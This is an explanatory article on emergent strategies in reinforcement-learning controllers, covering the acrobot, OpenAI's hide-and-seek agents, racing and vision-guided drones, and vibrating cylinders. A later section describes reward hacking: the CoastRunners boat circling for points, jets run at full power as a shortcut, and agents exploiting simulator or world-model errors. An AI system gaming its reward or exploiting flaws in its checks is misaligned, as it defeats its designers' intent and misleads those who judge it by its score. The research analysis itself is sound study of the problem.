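# Emergent strategies discovered by reinforcement learning controllers and how to predict them

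## What is a learned controller, and when is its strategy emergent?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands. An autopilot's controller, for example, reads an aircraft's attitude and sets its control surfaces. For most of the history of engineering, people wrote these rules, usually after working out equations for the machine. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller by trial and error to raise that score. Engineers have used this method to make robots walk, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, also mentions balloon navigation and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. The reward defines success but not how the machine should move, so training often settles on a way of moving that nobody had described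 beforehand.

### How training works

At each time step $t$, the controller receives an observation $o_t$, such as a set of joint angles and speeds, and outputs an action $a_t$, such as a motor torque. The environment (the machine and its surroundings, real or simulated) then moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, Redman (2026) writes this loop as a control system in which $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$ describes the physics, $o_t = h(s_t, a_t)$ describes the sensor readings, and $a_t = m(o_t)$ describes the controller, also called the policy. Training can change only $m$, which is now usually a neural network. The record of states, actions and rewards from one run is called a trajectory.

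Training tries to maximise the return, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The objective is an expectation because starting states vary and controllers pick actions partly at random while they learn. Since the sum covers the whole run, an action that loses reward now can be worth taking if it leads to more reward later.

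The most common training algorithm in robotics is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The network outputs a probability for each possible action. The algorithm runs the current controller for a while, often in many copies, and a learned value function estimates the return to expect from each state. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of an action is how much better things went after it than that estimate. PPO belongs to the policy-gradient family, which takes a batch of $N$ recorded time steps and shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ along

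$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. PPO's own contribution is a brake. With its usual setting, an action that had probability 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12, and the algorithm then goes back for fresh data. The brake matters a good deal: on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random controller scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without.

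This update raises and lowers the probability of single actions and has no term for gaits, rhythms or plans. Longer patterns form because actions early in a pattern receive credit for reward that arrives later.

Most controllers learn in a simulator because trial and error takes many attempts, and a real robot would often fall. Schulman and colleagues trained on each of those tasks for a million time steps. *Multi-Gait Learning* ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, using algorithms that reuse older data, which PPO discards. PPO remains the de facto choice for controllers that will move to hardware, according to *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), partly because it benefits from this kind of parallel simulation.

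Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the physical parameters during training so that the controller cannot rely on any one value. For a walking humanoid, *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) varies static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and joint stiffness from 80 to 500, and shifts the torso's centre of mass by up to five centimetres. If this works, the controller runs on the real robot without further training. Randomisation also affects strategy, because training will favour a way of moving that earns reasonable reward on every floor in the range over one that earns reward only on a high-friction floor.

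### A small example: the acrobot

The acrobot is a pendulum made of two links, with a motor only at the joint between them. Sutton (1996), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared it to a gymnast on a high bar whose hands cannot exert any torque. In the version from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, the links start out hanging almost still. At each step the controller applies a torque of −1, 0 or +1 newton metre at the joint. It loses one point per step until the free tip rises more than one link's length above the fixed end. A run lasts at most 500 steps.

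With Sutton's constants (each link is one metre long and weighs one kilogram, with its weight centred halfway along), a steady torque of 1 newton metre can hold the elbow bent by only about 16 degrees against gravity, so the motor cannot lift the tip directly to the line. The lowest-energy position with the tip on the line has the upper link horizontal and the lower one pointing straight up, and it holds about 24.5 joules more energy than hanging at rest. The motor adds energy at a rate equal to torque times elbow speed, so the elbow has to travel at least 24.5 radians, nearly four full turns, with the torque in the direction of travel the whole way. The motor therefore has to build up the energy over several swings, reversing its torque when the elbow reverses.

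In *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (2026), a comparison of PPO variants, the undiscounted return starts near −500 and begins to climb after 80,000 to 100,000 steps, as the trained acrobot controllers find ways to build momentum. The best variant ends at about −77. A flat start is expected with this reward, because all runs score the same until one reaches the line by luck, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring one behaviour over another. On a personal project page, Gerber writes that another trained acrobot swings its free-moving joint higher and higher, then appears to rely on chance to flick the tip over the line.

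A controller simple enough to read shows the same principle. *BASIL* (2025) used genetic search, with no neural network or gradients, to evolve a short list of if-then rules for the task. One rule can never apply because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, and the last rule and the fallback prescribe the same torque, so the list reduces to a single condition. The controller pushes forwards if the elbow is turning forwards and the upper link is not swinging forwards faster than half a radian per second. Otherwise, it pushes backwards. This mostly means pushing the way the elbow is already moving. The controller averaged −75.1, compared with −94.2 for a neural network that the same study trained.

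### Actions, strategies and goals

The torque applied at a single step is an action. One action reveals little by itself and can mislead. In the mountain-car task, which Sutton used alongside the acrobot, the engine is too weak for the slope, so the car has to drive away from its goal first, and anyone who saw only the first second would guess the wrong destination.

A strategy is a pattern in a controller's behavior that holds over many steps, such as "push with the elbow's motion, so that each swing goes higher." This description covers thousands of torque sequences from different starting positions, and it would still fit the controller if a few torques changed.

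A goal is different from a strategy. The designer's goal is a raised tip. Saying that the controller has that goal too means guessing what it would do in other circumstances, for instance that it would find another way to the line if the usual one stopped working. Behaviour like the acrobot's is good evidence for a strategy but rather weak evidence for a goal. The controller's six observations are the sines and cosines of two angles and two angular velocities, and they don't include the height of the line. If someone raised the line by half a link, the controller would respond to each state exactly as before.

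### Emergent relative to what?

Neither the points lost per step nor the height of the line specifies swinging back and forth. Pumping is therefore an emergent strategy, here meaning a regular way of achieving reward that nobody wrote into the reward, any demonstrations or the controller's structure.

Each part of that definition excludes some behavior. *Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning-based Control of an Acrobot* (2020) set its algorithm to control the acrobot's energy directly, so reaching a given energy was part of the specification, though the timing of the pushes was not. Similarly, a robot trained to imitate recordings of people walking is doing what was specified when it walks like a person. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning And Local Control* (Gillen, Molnar and Byl, 2020) addressed a harder acrobot task that includes balancing at the top, and used a conventional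 hand-designed controller for the balancing. Only the swing-up was learned, so only the swing-up could be emergent. A strategy can be emergent whether or not it is desirable. Some emergent strategies collect reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the simulator and defeat the designer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

Many writers on emergence would also include surprise in the definition. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) describes a three-part test that Ronald and colleagues proposed in 1999: a designer describes the system in one language, an observer describes its behaviour in another, and the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. *AI Finds A Way* likewise selects cases that astonished the researchers involved. On this view, behaviour that was predicted cannot be emergent. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*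 (2025) accepts this and calls predicting emergence contradictory, since the only way to know is to "press play and find out".

The acrobot shows the problem with using surprise as the test for emergence. Pumping might surprise a newcomer, but it could not have surprised Spong and Praly (1997), who designed an acrobot controller by hand to swing the second link in phase with the first so that the amplitude grows with each swing. Nor would it surprise an athlete in kiiking, the sport of riding a rigid swing over the top of its frame. *Optimal strategies for kiiking* (2023) used PPO and an energy-based reward to train a controller on a model of such a swing. The controller learned to stand up fast at the bottom and squat near the turning points, much as the athletes do. If surprise were the criterion, the same controller would be emergent for some viewers and not for others, and would stop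 being emergent once somebody explained it. *On Complexity and Emergence* objects to the surprise test for the second reason, and instead defines emergence by what was missing from the system's specification.

Some definitions of emergence try to remove the observer. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) bases an objective definition on computational irreducibility, which roughly means that there is no shortcut to running the system step by step. Mark Bedau's 1997 definition of "weak emergence", reproduced in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), is similar. Under it, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale dynamics, but only by simulation. This seems too strict for controllers. The energy estimate above predicts pumping without simulation, so the exact sequence of torques might qualify as weakly emergent, but the strategy itself would not.

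*Detection and emergence* (2011) argues that every definition of emergence implicitly relies on somebody detecting something, and a person does have to choose which variables to measure and at what resolution. But the regularity does not depend on that person's expectations. Martius and Olbrich (2018), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, measure the structure in a robot's movements by predictive information, the number of bits that the past of a signal such as a joint angle provides about its future. The value changes with the resolution, but for a given variable and resolution it is a property of the movement, whether or not anyone finds the movement surprising.

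It is useful to distinguish what a designer wrote down from what follows from it. Pumping follows from the reward and the laws of motion, but the designer did not write it down. If that counted as specifying pumping without noticing, designers would specify every optimal behaviour of every machine, and no optimal behaviour could be called emergent. Somebody might still derive an emergent strategy like pumping in advance, because it follows from the reward and the physics.

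### Four things one might predict

Whether we can predict such strategies depends on what we want to know and when. Before training, we know only the reward, the physics and the choice of algorithm, so we can predict at most the kind of strategy. For the acrobot, we can predict that much from the energy estimate, but not the number of swings or whether the elbow will be bent or straight when the tip crosses the line.

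Anyone who has a trained controller's network and the current observation can compute its next action, or at least the probability of each possible action. Prediction is harder for someone who cannot see the network, needs to look many steps ahead, or wants a description of the controller's behavior that is shorter than the network itself.

Good performance in training can be a poor guide to behaviour in new conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) reports a competition in which teams built acrobot controllers in simulation and then ran them on a real machine, with outside disturbances. The two best controllers in simulation had similar scores, 0.66 and 0.63. On the real machine, the first succeeded in one of ten swing-up attempts and the second in eight. A third controller, which had learned from data recorded on the real machine, succeeded in all ten.

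Finally, an average score does not establish the worst case. A controller that averages −77 on the simulated acrobot could still fail to bring the tip to the line from some starting state. Gymnasium draws both starting angles and both starting speeds from a continuous range between −0.1 and 0.1, so no number of test runs can cover every starting state. Guaranteeing that the controller never fails requires showing that it succeeds from all of them, even if its strategy is completely understood.

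## What strategies have controllers found on their own?

An engineer could have predicted the acrobot's swinging before any training. In bigger tasks, researchers have mostly explained strategies only after they appeared in training. Some of the clearest cases come from simulated hide-and-seek, racing drones and a pair of vibrating cylinders in a water channel. The reward in each case is short enough to write out, so we can see what it left unspecified.

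### Hide-and-seek

The oldest of these results comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. They trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls, which the players could push around and lock in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team had one to three members, a game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

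According to OpenAI's account of the project, the hiders score +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. Nobody scores during the opening phase, and players receive a penalty for straying too far outside the arena. The reward has no term for touching a box, building anything or climbing a ramp. The controllers learned with PPO by playing against each other (self-play).

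At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to use the opening phase to push boxes and walls together into a shelter, which made chasing useless. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to push the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

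None of this surprised the researchers, who now suspected that the agents had finished learning. Then, after almost 390 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena, looking over the shelter walls. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta Magazine. The team called this strategy box surfing. By 458 million games, the hiders prevented it by also locking the boxes during the opening phase.

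The "autocurriculum" of the title is this sequence of problems that the two teams set each other. Building a shelter doesn't help the hiders until the seekers can chase them, and the seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to climb into. The reward and the physics stayed the same throughout, but each team's task changed whenever the other team improved.

Box surfing works in the simulator, though a person could not do it. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that a player can apply a force to itself whether or not it is standing on the ground, so a player on top of a box can propel itself and take the box along. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. In an early version with no outer walls, hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between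 themselves and the seekers. The team stopped this by enclosing the arena.

OpenAI counts box surfing among the six main strategies but describes ramp removal as an abuse of the simulator's contact physics. The training algorithm does not distinguish between them. Both tricks raise the score by using something that the simulator allows and the real world does not.

The strategies were hard to track during training from reward alone. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat reward can mean that both are improving or that neither is. Statistics on object movement help, but OpenAI points out that the distance a box has moved does not show its direction. People therefore named the strategies partly by watching the games.

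OpenAI tested whether exploration alone, without an opponent, would produce the same strategies by rewarding players for reaching states they had rarely visited. These players moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and their handling of objects became less meaningful as the researchers defined states in more detail. This is decent evidence that competition mattered, although it covers only one family of exploration methods.

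Batch size also affected which strategies emerged. Controllers trained on small batches (8,000 or 16,000 samples per update) never got as far as defending the ramps within their allotted games, while those trained on larger batches did. A prediction based only on the reward and the physics would have been the same for both.

The skills were also rather narrow. OpenAI gave the trained players separate tests, some of which involved moving objects. They did better than newly initialised controllers on many tests but did not learn drastically faster. The players could place boxes precisely to build a shelter in the game, but they could not reuse that skill elsewhere even after a little further training.

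Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta at the time that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work. That seems fair, since OpenAI used the same algorithms and infrastructure as in its earlier projects. But this reuse also makes the result more useful here, because the new strategies must have come from the game and the opponents rather than from a better learning algorithm.

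### Drones that race each other

The hide-and-seek agents ran only in a forgiving simulator, so it remained unclear whether competition would also produce new strategies for a real machine. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained controllers to race pairs of 32-gram, four-rotor drones against each other in simulation, then ran the controllers on real drones without further training. Each controller receives its own drone's velocity and attitude, the corners of the next two gates, and the opponent's position and velocity.

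A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and another 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its run and 0.1 for each step in contact with something. It also loses points for commanding fast rotation. Both tracks have six gate passes per lap, so before deductions a drone earns 110 points if it leads for the whole lap and 30 if it trails throughout.

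This reward gives even a losing drone 5 points at every gate, which guides it around the track, so Pasumarti and colleagues slightly overstate it when they call it a reward for winning. But it gives no points for speed, overtaking or getting in a rival's way.

The usual reward for learned drone racing is progress towards the next gate:

$$r_t^{\text{progress}} = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of that gate. It gives the controller feedback at every step. The study compared four controllers, using each kind of reward with and without an opponent in training. For the competitive version of the progress reward, it added a term for overtaking.

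Drones that train alone fly a clear track faster with the progress reward than with the race reward. On a figure-of-eight, they averaged 4.76 seconds per lap with the progress reward and 5.29 with the race reward. On a harder track with six gates, the times were 5.68 and 6.42 seconds. When a drone has no rival, the race reward favors speed only through the discount factor.

When a drone trains against a rival, flying slowly means losing, so the same race reward produces fast flight. In simulated three-lap races, the controller trained this way beat the one trained alone on a progress reward in all 50 races on the figure-of-eight and in 42 of 50 on the harder track. It won about 91% of its races across all opponents and tracks. Its weakest results were on the clear figure-of-eight, where it won 62% against the drone trained alone with the race reward and 66% against the one whose reward had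 progress and overtaking terms. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results largely to opponents that crashed into it or flew erratically.

The difference was largest with obstacles, which the researchers placed so that a drone has to move away from the next gate before it can reach it. The solo progress-trained drone never completed a lap on either track. The study blames the reward for discouraging the detour, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If we ignore discounting, the progress terms between two gates add up to

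$$\sum_t (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_{\text{start}} - d_{\text{end}}$$

which is the same for every route. A drone that went around the obstacle would earn back everything it lost by backing away. The trouble more likely lies in exploration: a half-trained controller loses reward as soon as it backs away, and it has not yet found the rest of the route. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that dense rewards constrain exploration.

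The best evidence that competition itself helps comes from the two controllers with the same race reward. The one that trained alone handled the figure-of-eight with obstacles, finishing 98% of its runs, but on the harder track with obstacles it finished none, although it managed a few single laps. The one that trained with an opponent could race there. The two set-ups differ only in the number of drones. (There is one small unfairness: competitive training produces two controllers and the study kept the better one, so it had an extra chance of success.)

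The evidence for tactics is more mixed. To test whether the controller responds to its rival, the researchers compared how it flew against an active rival and after the rival had crashed. After the crash, its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed through the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. This fits the reward, because once the rival is out, the drone leads at every remaining gate however slowly it flies, and extra speed mostly adds a risk of crashing. The comparison is a good test because the controller and the track stay the same and only the rival changes.

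There is much less evidence for blocking. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead entered a gate on a wide line and forced its rival outwards into the frame. When the opponent had crashed, the drone flew a safer path. The leader may well have gone wide in response to its rival, but a fast drone can also run wide by accident, and one example can't show which happened. A better test would compare how often the leader goes wide with and without a rival on its outside.

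On hardware, the gap between simulated and real speed was 0.43 metres per second for the competitive controller and 0.76 for the solo progress-trained one. The competitive controller crashed less and was the only one to complete the real figure-of-eight with obstacles. On the harder track, it won two of three races against the progress-trained drone and drew the third. These results are encouraging, but each pairing raced only three times.

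The controller trained with progress and overtaking reward terms transferred badly to hardware and lost to the other opponents in the real races, yet it drew all three of its races against the competitive controller. The competitive controller crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the same gate. It apparently had more trouble with a bad opponent than with a good one, presumably because its training partner had never flown like that.

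### A drone that watches the gates

A progress reward leaves a controller less freedom, but strategies can still emerge. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) used a progress reward in *Dream to Fly* and found that the controller developed a strategy for where to point the drone's camera, which was not part of the reward.

Their drone had to fly through gates using only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels from an onboard camera. It had no measurement of its position, speed or attitude. The reward was

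$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.01\,\lVert\omega_t\rVert$$

at ordinary steps, where $\omega_t$ is the drone's rotation rate, with +10 for passing a gate and −4 for a collision. Earlier vision-based racing drones generally had an additional term for keeping the gates in view. This reward had none, and if anything its rotation penalty makes it slightly costly to turn the camera.

The controller learned with DreamerV3, an algorithm that first trains a world model, or learned simulator. The model compresses each image into a short code, combines it with a memory of earlier images and actions, and predicts the next code and reward. The controller then practises inside the model on simulated flights of 16 steps. This worked on all three test tracks, though training took 240 hours. Two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, failed to learn useful flying from the same images in 20 million steps.

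The trained drone consistently turned its camera towards the gates. According to Romero and colleagues, it did this because the gates stay clear at such a low resolution while the background blurs, which makes them the best guide to the drone's position. A drone that loses sight of them is more likely to miss a gate or hit something, and both reduce its reward.

The drone's camera might instead point at the next gate simply because the drone faces the way it is flying, which is usually towards that gate. To separate the two explanations, the researchers put two extra gates at the edge of the track. These appeared in the images, but the drone did not have to fly through them and received no reward for seeing them. A controller trained with the extra gates divided its view more evenly between them and the real ones.

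Direction of travel does not easily explain this, and the blocking claim has not been tested in this way. However, the result comes from arrows drawn along the flight path, not from a measurement of how much of the time each gate was in view. Training a drone that received its exact position along with the images would also have been useful. If the need for information explains the behaviour, that drone should do much less to keep the gates in view.

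Romero and colleagues also flew the controller on a real quadrotor at up to 9 metres per second, and the camera again followed the gates. However, the images still came from the simulator, which rendered what the drone would have seen from its current position. The strategy therefore worked with real aerodynamics and motors, but it has not yet been tested with real camera images.

### Two cylinders in a water channel

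The last case used no simulator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations*, Sababha and Daqaq (2026) hung two aluminium cylinders in flowing water, one behind the other. Springs let each cylinder move from side to side, and a motor could spin it about its own axis. Water passing a cylinder sheds swirls (vortices) from alternate sides, and each vortex pulls the cylinder sideways. If the pulls come at about the rate at which the cylinder naturally swings on its springs, the vibration builds up. Pipes and cables in the sea have a similar problem. The natural frequency was 1.35 Hz for the upstream cylinder and 1.31 Hz for the downstream one. Without control, the cylinders swung by about 0.6 and 0.7 of a diameter.

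The reward was

$$r = -w_u\,\mathrm{RMS}(y_u) - w_d\,\mathrm{RMS}(y_d)$$

where $y_u$ and $y_d$ are the upstream and downstream displacements, RMS is their root-mean-square size over the last half second, and both weights were 0.5. It contains nothing about how the motors should turn, and there is no charge for using them hard. The controller received the last 15 displacements and motor commands and chose new commands ten times a second. PPO trained it directly on the apparatus.

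The trained controller kept switching both motors between full power in one direction and full power in the other. The motors' inertia smoothed this into a steady oscillation at about 2.27 Hz, and the two motors stayed out of step by a nearly constant amount. The upstream vibration fell by 96% and the downstream vibration by 94%.

No regular pattern appeared in the first 40 episodes, each about 26 seconds long. Over the next 40, the timing between the two motors settled first, and then their frequency climbed to its final value. Only small adjustments followed. Eighty episodes amount to about 34 minutes of running time, very little compared with 458 million games.

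Sababha and Daqaq call the mechanism detuning. They say that turning the upstream cylinder back and forth at 2.27 Hz makes it shed vortices at the same frequency, which is too fast to set it swinging at 1.35 Hz. The downstream cylinder vibrates because vortices arriving from upstream interact with the flow around its own surface, and the offset between the motors is supposed to disrupt that interaction.

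The researchers measured the cylinders' movements and the motors' speeds but not the water, and they say a detailed study of the vortices was outside the scope of the work. Earlier simulations and experiments on single cylinders support the upstream half of the account, but the downstream half is more of a conjecture. The obvious experiment would be to drive the motors at a range of fixed frequencies and offsets, with no learned controller, and see which ones reduce the vibration.

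Detuning also doesn't explain why the frequency was 2.27 Hz and not, say, 3 Hz. The reason may be the motors, which reverse every 0.22 seconds at 2.27 Hz and need about 0.2 seconds to reach full speed. Faster switching would have weakened the rotation, so training may have raised the frequency until it reached the motors' limits. Training with faster motors would test this explanation.

The study's other experiments test the detuning account indirectly. With only the upstream motor and equal weights, the controller settled on 2.01 Hz and suppressed the upstream vibration but not the downstream one. When the researchers changed the weights to 0.2 upstream and 0.8 downstream, it found a different strategy, a slow oscillation at 0.7 Hz that cut the vibrations by 70% and 90%. Both frequencies are well away from the natural one, as detuning requires. But the account is consistent with frequencies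 both far above and far below the natural one, so its prediction is not very precise.

Working out which strategy is best for the reward may not predict what a controller will learn, because training can settle on a worse one. With equal weights, it settled on the fast oscillation, which reduced only one of the vibrations. The slow oscillation greatly reduced both, so it would have scored better under these weights also. Sababha and Daqaq attribute this outcome to the time the wake takes to reach the second cylinder. That delay is less than a second, so with their discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later reward keeps more than 90% of its weight. The difficulty was probably in connecting that reward with the command that caused it.

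In a further set-up, they moved the downstream cylinder sideways by one diameter, and training with these weights failed. They then trained in two stages, at first penalising only the downstream vibration. The motor's main frequency was then 1.35 Hz, exactly the natural frequency of the upstream cylinder, which kept swinging widely. This fits the detuning account, because the reward did not penalise upstream vibration at this stage. Once they restored the upstream penalty, the controller combined a steady rotation with oscillations at about 0.35 and 1.5 Hz, and the vibrations fell by 70% upstream and 89% downstream. Sababha and Daqaq interpret the 1.5 Hz part as detuning again. This is less convincing, because 1.5 Hz is only about 11% above the natural frequency, compared with 68% for the original strategy.

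### What the cases have in common

Like the acrobot's reward, all of these rewards leave most of the behaviour unspecified, as do those of controllers that develop animal-like gaits or learn to track odours. Even the progress reward, which restricts a drone's path quite tightly, barely restricted the direction of its camera.

Controllers can use that freedom only if their surroundings contain something to exploit. For example, a box blocks a line of sight, a rival takes up space in a gate, and vortices respond to a cylinder's rotation. In an empty arena, hide-and-seek agents would presumably have learned only to chase and run away, however long they trained.

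Controllers don't always need long exploration to find a strategy. Hide-and-seek took hundreds of millions of games and the camera-pointing drone took 240 hours of training, but the cylinder controller needed only about half an hour. This is probably because every small reduction in vibration improved the cylinder controller's reward, whereas box surfing and the acrobot's swing-up are rewarded only after a series of steps has gone right.

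Strategies can also emerge without opponents, as they did in the camera and cylinder cases, but an opponent keeps changing the task. Competition produced one strategy after another in hide-and-seek, and in the drone study the two racers alternated in earning the higher reward during training. Competition also makes prediction harder, because the best behavior depends on what the opponent has learned so far.

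It is hard to know how common these strategies are, because researchers write up the ones they find striking and nobody counts the training runs that end in something dull. There are also few recorded cases of successful prediction. The hide-and-seek team expected the chasing and the shelters, but researchers explained the behaviour with the cameras and the cylinders only after it had appeared.

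## Why do controllers find strategies their designers did not want?

The training update depends only on the reward as written and the physics as simulated, not on what the designer intended. The controller will therefore learn an unwanted strategy if it earns a higher return than the intended one and the controller tries enough of it while exploring. Box surfing in hide-and-seek met both conditions.

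Dharna and colleagues divide such cases into flaws in the reward and weaknesses in the training environment. I would separate out a third source because it needs a different remedy. The machine's operators take some limits for granted, and nobody writes them into the reward or the simulator.

### When circling beats finishing

A well-known example of a flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei say they had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and hitting other boats, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

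A hypothetical boat race shows when an unwanted strategy earns more reward than the intended one. Suppose a boat needs 60 seconds to finish, and finishing earns 200 points and ends the run. Alternatively, the boat can reach a lagoon after 10 seconds and circle there, earning one point per second until the run ends. Without discounting, circling earns $H - 10$ points in a run of $H$ seconds, so it beats finishing once $H$ exceeds 210. The best strategy is therefore to finish the race if runs last three minutes, but to circle if they last four.

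If there is no time limit and the discount factor is $\gamma$ per second, circling wins when

$$\frac{\gamma^{11}}{1-\gamma} > 200\,\gamma^{60}$$

Circling is the best strategy when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.957 or above about 0.993, and racing is best in between. When $\gamma$ is low, a bonus a minute away is worth almost nothing. When it is high, the endless small rewards from circling add up to more than the bonus. Even a small change in $\gamma$, from 0.99 to 0.995, switches the best strategy from racing to circling.

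With a discount factor of 0.995, a bonus above about 256 points would make finishing the best strategy again. Without a discount or a time limit, no bonus is large enough. It would be safer to reward each target only once, or to use the progress reward from drone racing, whose terms cancel around any closed loop if we ignore discounting.

As with the vibrating cylinders, training may not find the best strategy. Finishing is better at 0.99, but a half-trained boat will probably hit some targets long before it first completes the course by luck, so it might well learn to stay in the lagoon anyway.

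### Jets at full power

The CoastRunners score left out the thing its users cared about. A reward can also mention every goal and still go wrong because of how it trades them off. Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated flow past a cylinder with two small jets on its surface, one of which sucks in as much fluid as the other blows out. They wanted low drag and a steady lift near zero. Their first reward was

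$$r = C_{D,0} - C_D - \omega\,|C_L|$$

where $C_D$ and $C_L$ are the drag and lift coefficients, $C_{D,0}$ is the drag without control, and $\omega$ sets how much lift matters. The controller received readings from probes in the flow at the current moment only.

At a Reynolds number of 400, the highest Jia and Xu tested and the one where the wake is hardest to steady, the first controller left the forces oscillating. They then changed some of PPO's settings but kept the same reward, and the new controller ran the jets at their limits. Drag fell a lot, and lift rose to its maximum. The reward curve converged smoothly, so anyone who watched only that curve would have thought training had gone well. Jia and Xu call this a shortcut. The reward rises whenever the cut in drag exceeds $\omega$ times the added lift, and it includes no penalty for running the jets hard.

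Running at full power is not in itself a sign of reward hacking. The controller for the vibrating cylinders also ran its motors at full power, but it achieved what the researchers wanted. Here the lift was supposed to stay near zero.

The new reward was

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \bar{C}_D - \omega_1\,|\bar{C}_L| - \omega_2\,(\sigma_{C_D} + \sigma_{C_L})$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the average drag without control, the bars are moving averages and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation over one cycle of vortex shedding. Jia and Xu also gave the controller a history of probe readings, since a single snapshot does not show how the flow is changing. With both changes, the best controller cut drag by 34% and lift fluctuations by 99%. At Reynolds numbers of 100, 200 and 300, the drag reductions were 8%, 20% and 28%.

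The history clearly mattered, because the forces still oscillated when the new reward was used without it. The new formula's contribution is less clear, because Jia and Xu did not test the history with the old reward. I also doubt that the formula alone prevents the shortcut. If the jets stayed at one limit, the forces would probably be fairly steady, so the new variability terms would be small and only the lift penalty would discourage the shortcut, as before. Jia and Xu recommend constraints on extreme jet use, but their new reward still does not penalize it.

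Better behaviour also meant slightly less drag reduction. One of the earlier controllers, with the jets in a different position, had cut drag by 37% while the lift kept oscillating, so a designer who cared only about drag would have preferred it.

### Errors in the simulated world

Sometimes the reward is fine but controllers exploit errors in the simulated physics, as when hide-and-seek players pushed ramps through walls. In early experiments for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit the tyres' grip. After the researchers added a friction limit, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide.

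A learned simulator is likely to contain more of these errors, since it can only be as good as its training data. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a scene from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a world model on the recordings and then trained a small controller entirely inside it. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. (They used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning, but it also selects controllers by score alone.)

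In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller found such tricks easily because its inputs included the model's internal state, which is a bit like letting a player read the game's memory.

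Their main remedy was to make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller averaged 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps of random play. At 1.15, it averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. The controllers that scored highest in the model thus scored lowest in the real game. Extra randomness helps because a trick that depends on one precise error in the model no longer works reliably. Too much randomness makes the task too hard to learn, and at 1.30 the real score fell to 753.

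The result at 0.1 is a somewhat different problem from the vanishing fireballs. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to exploit or learn. Both problems produce a high score in the model and a low one in the game, so the gap between the scores isn't enough to tell them apart. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose running the trained controller in the real environment, adding the new data to the model's training set, and repeating the process. This would correct the model errors that the controller had found.

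### Limits that nobody wrote down

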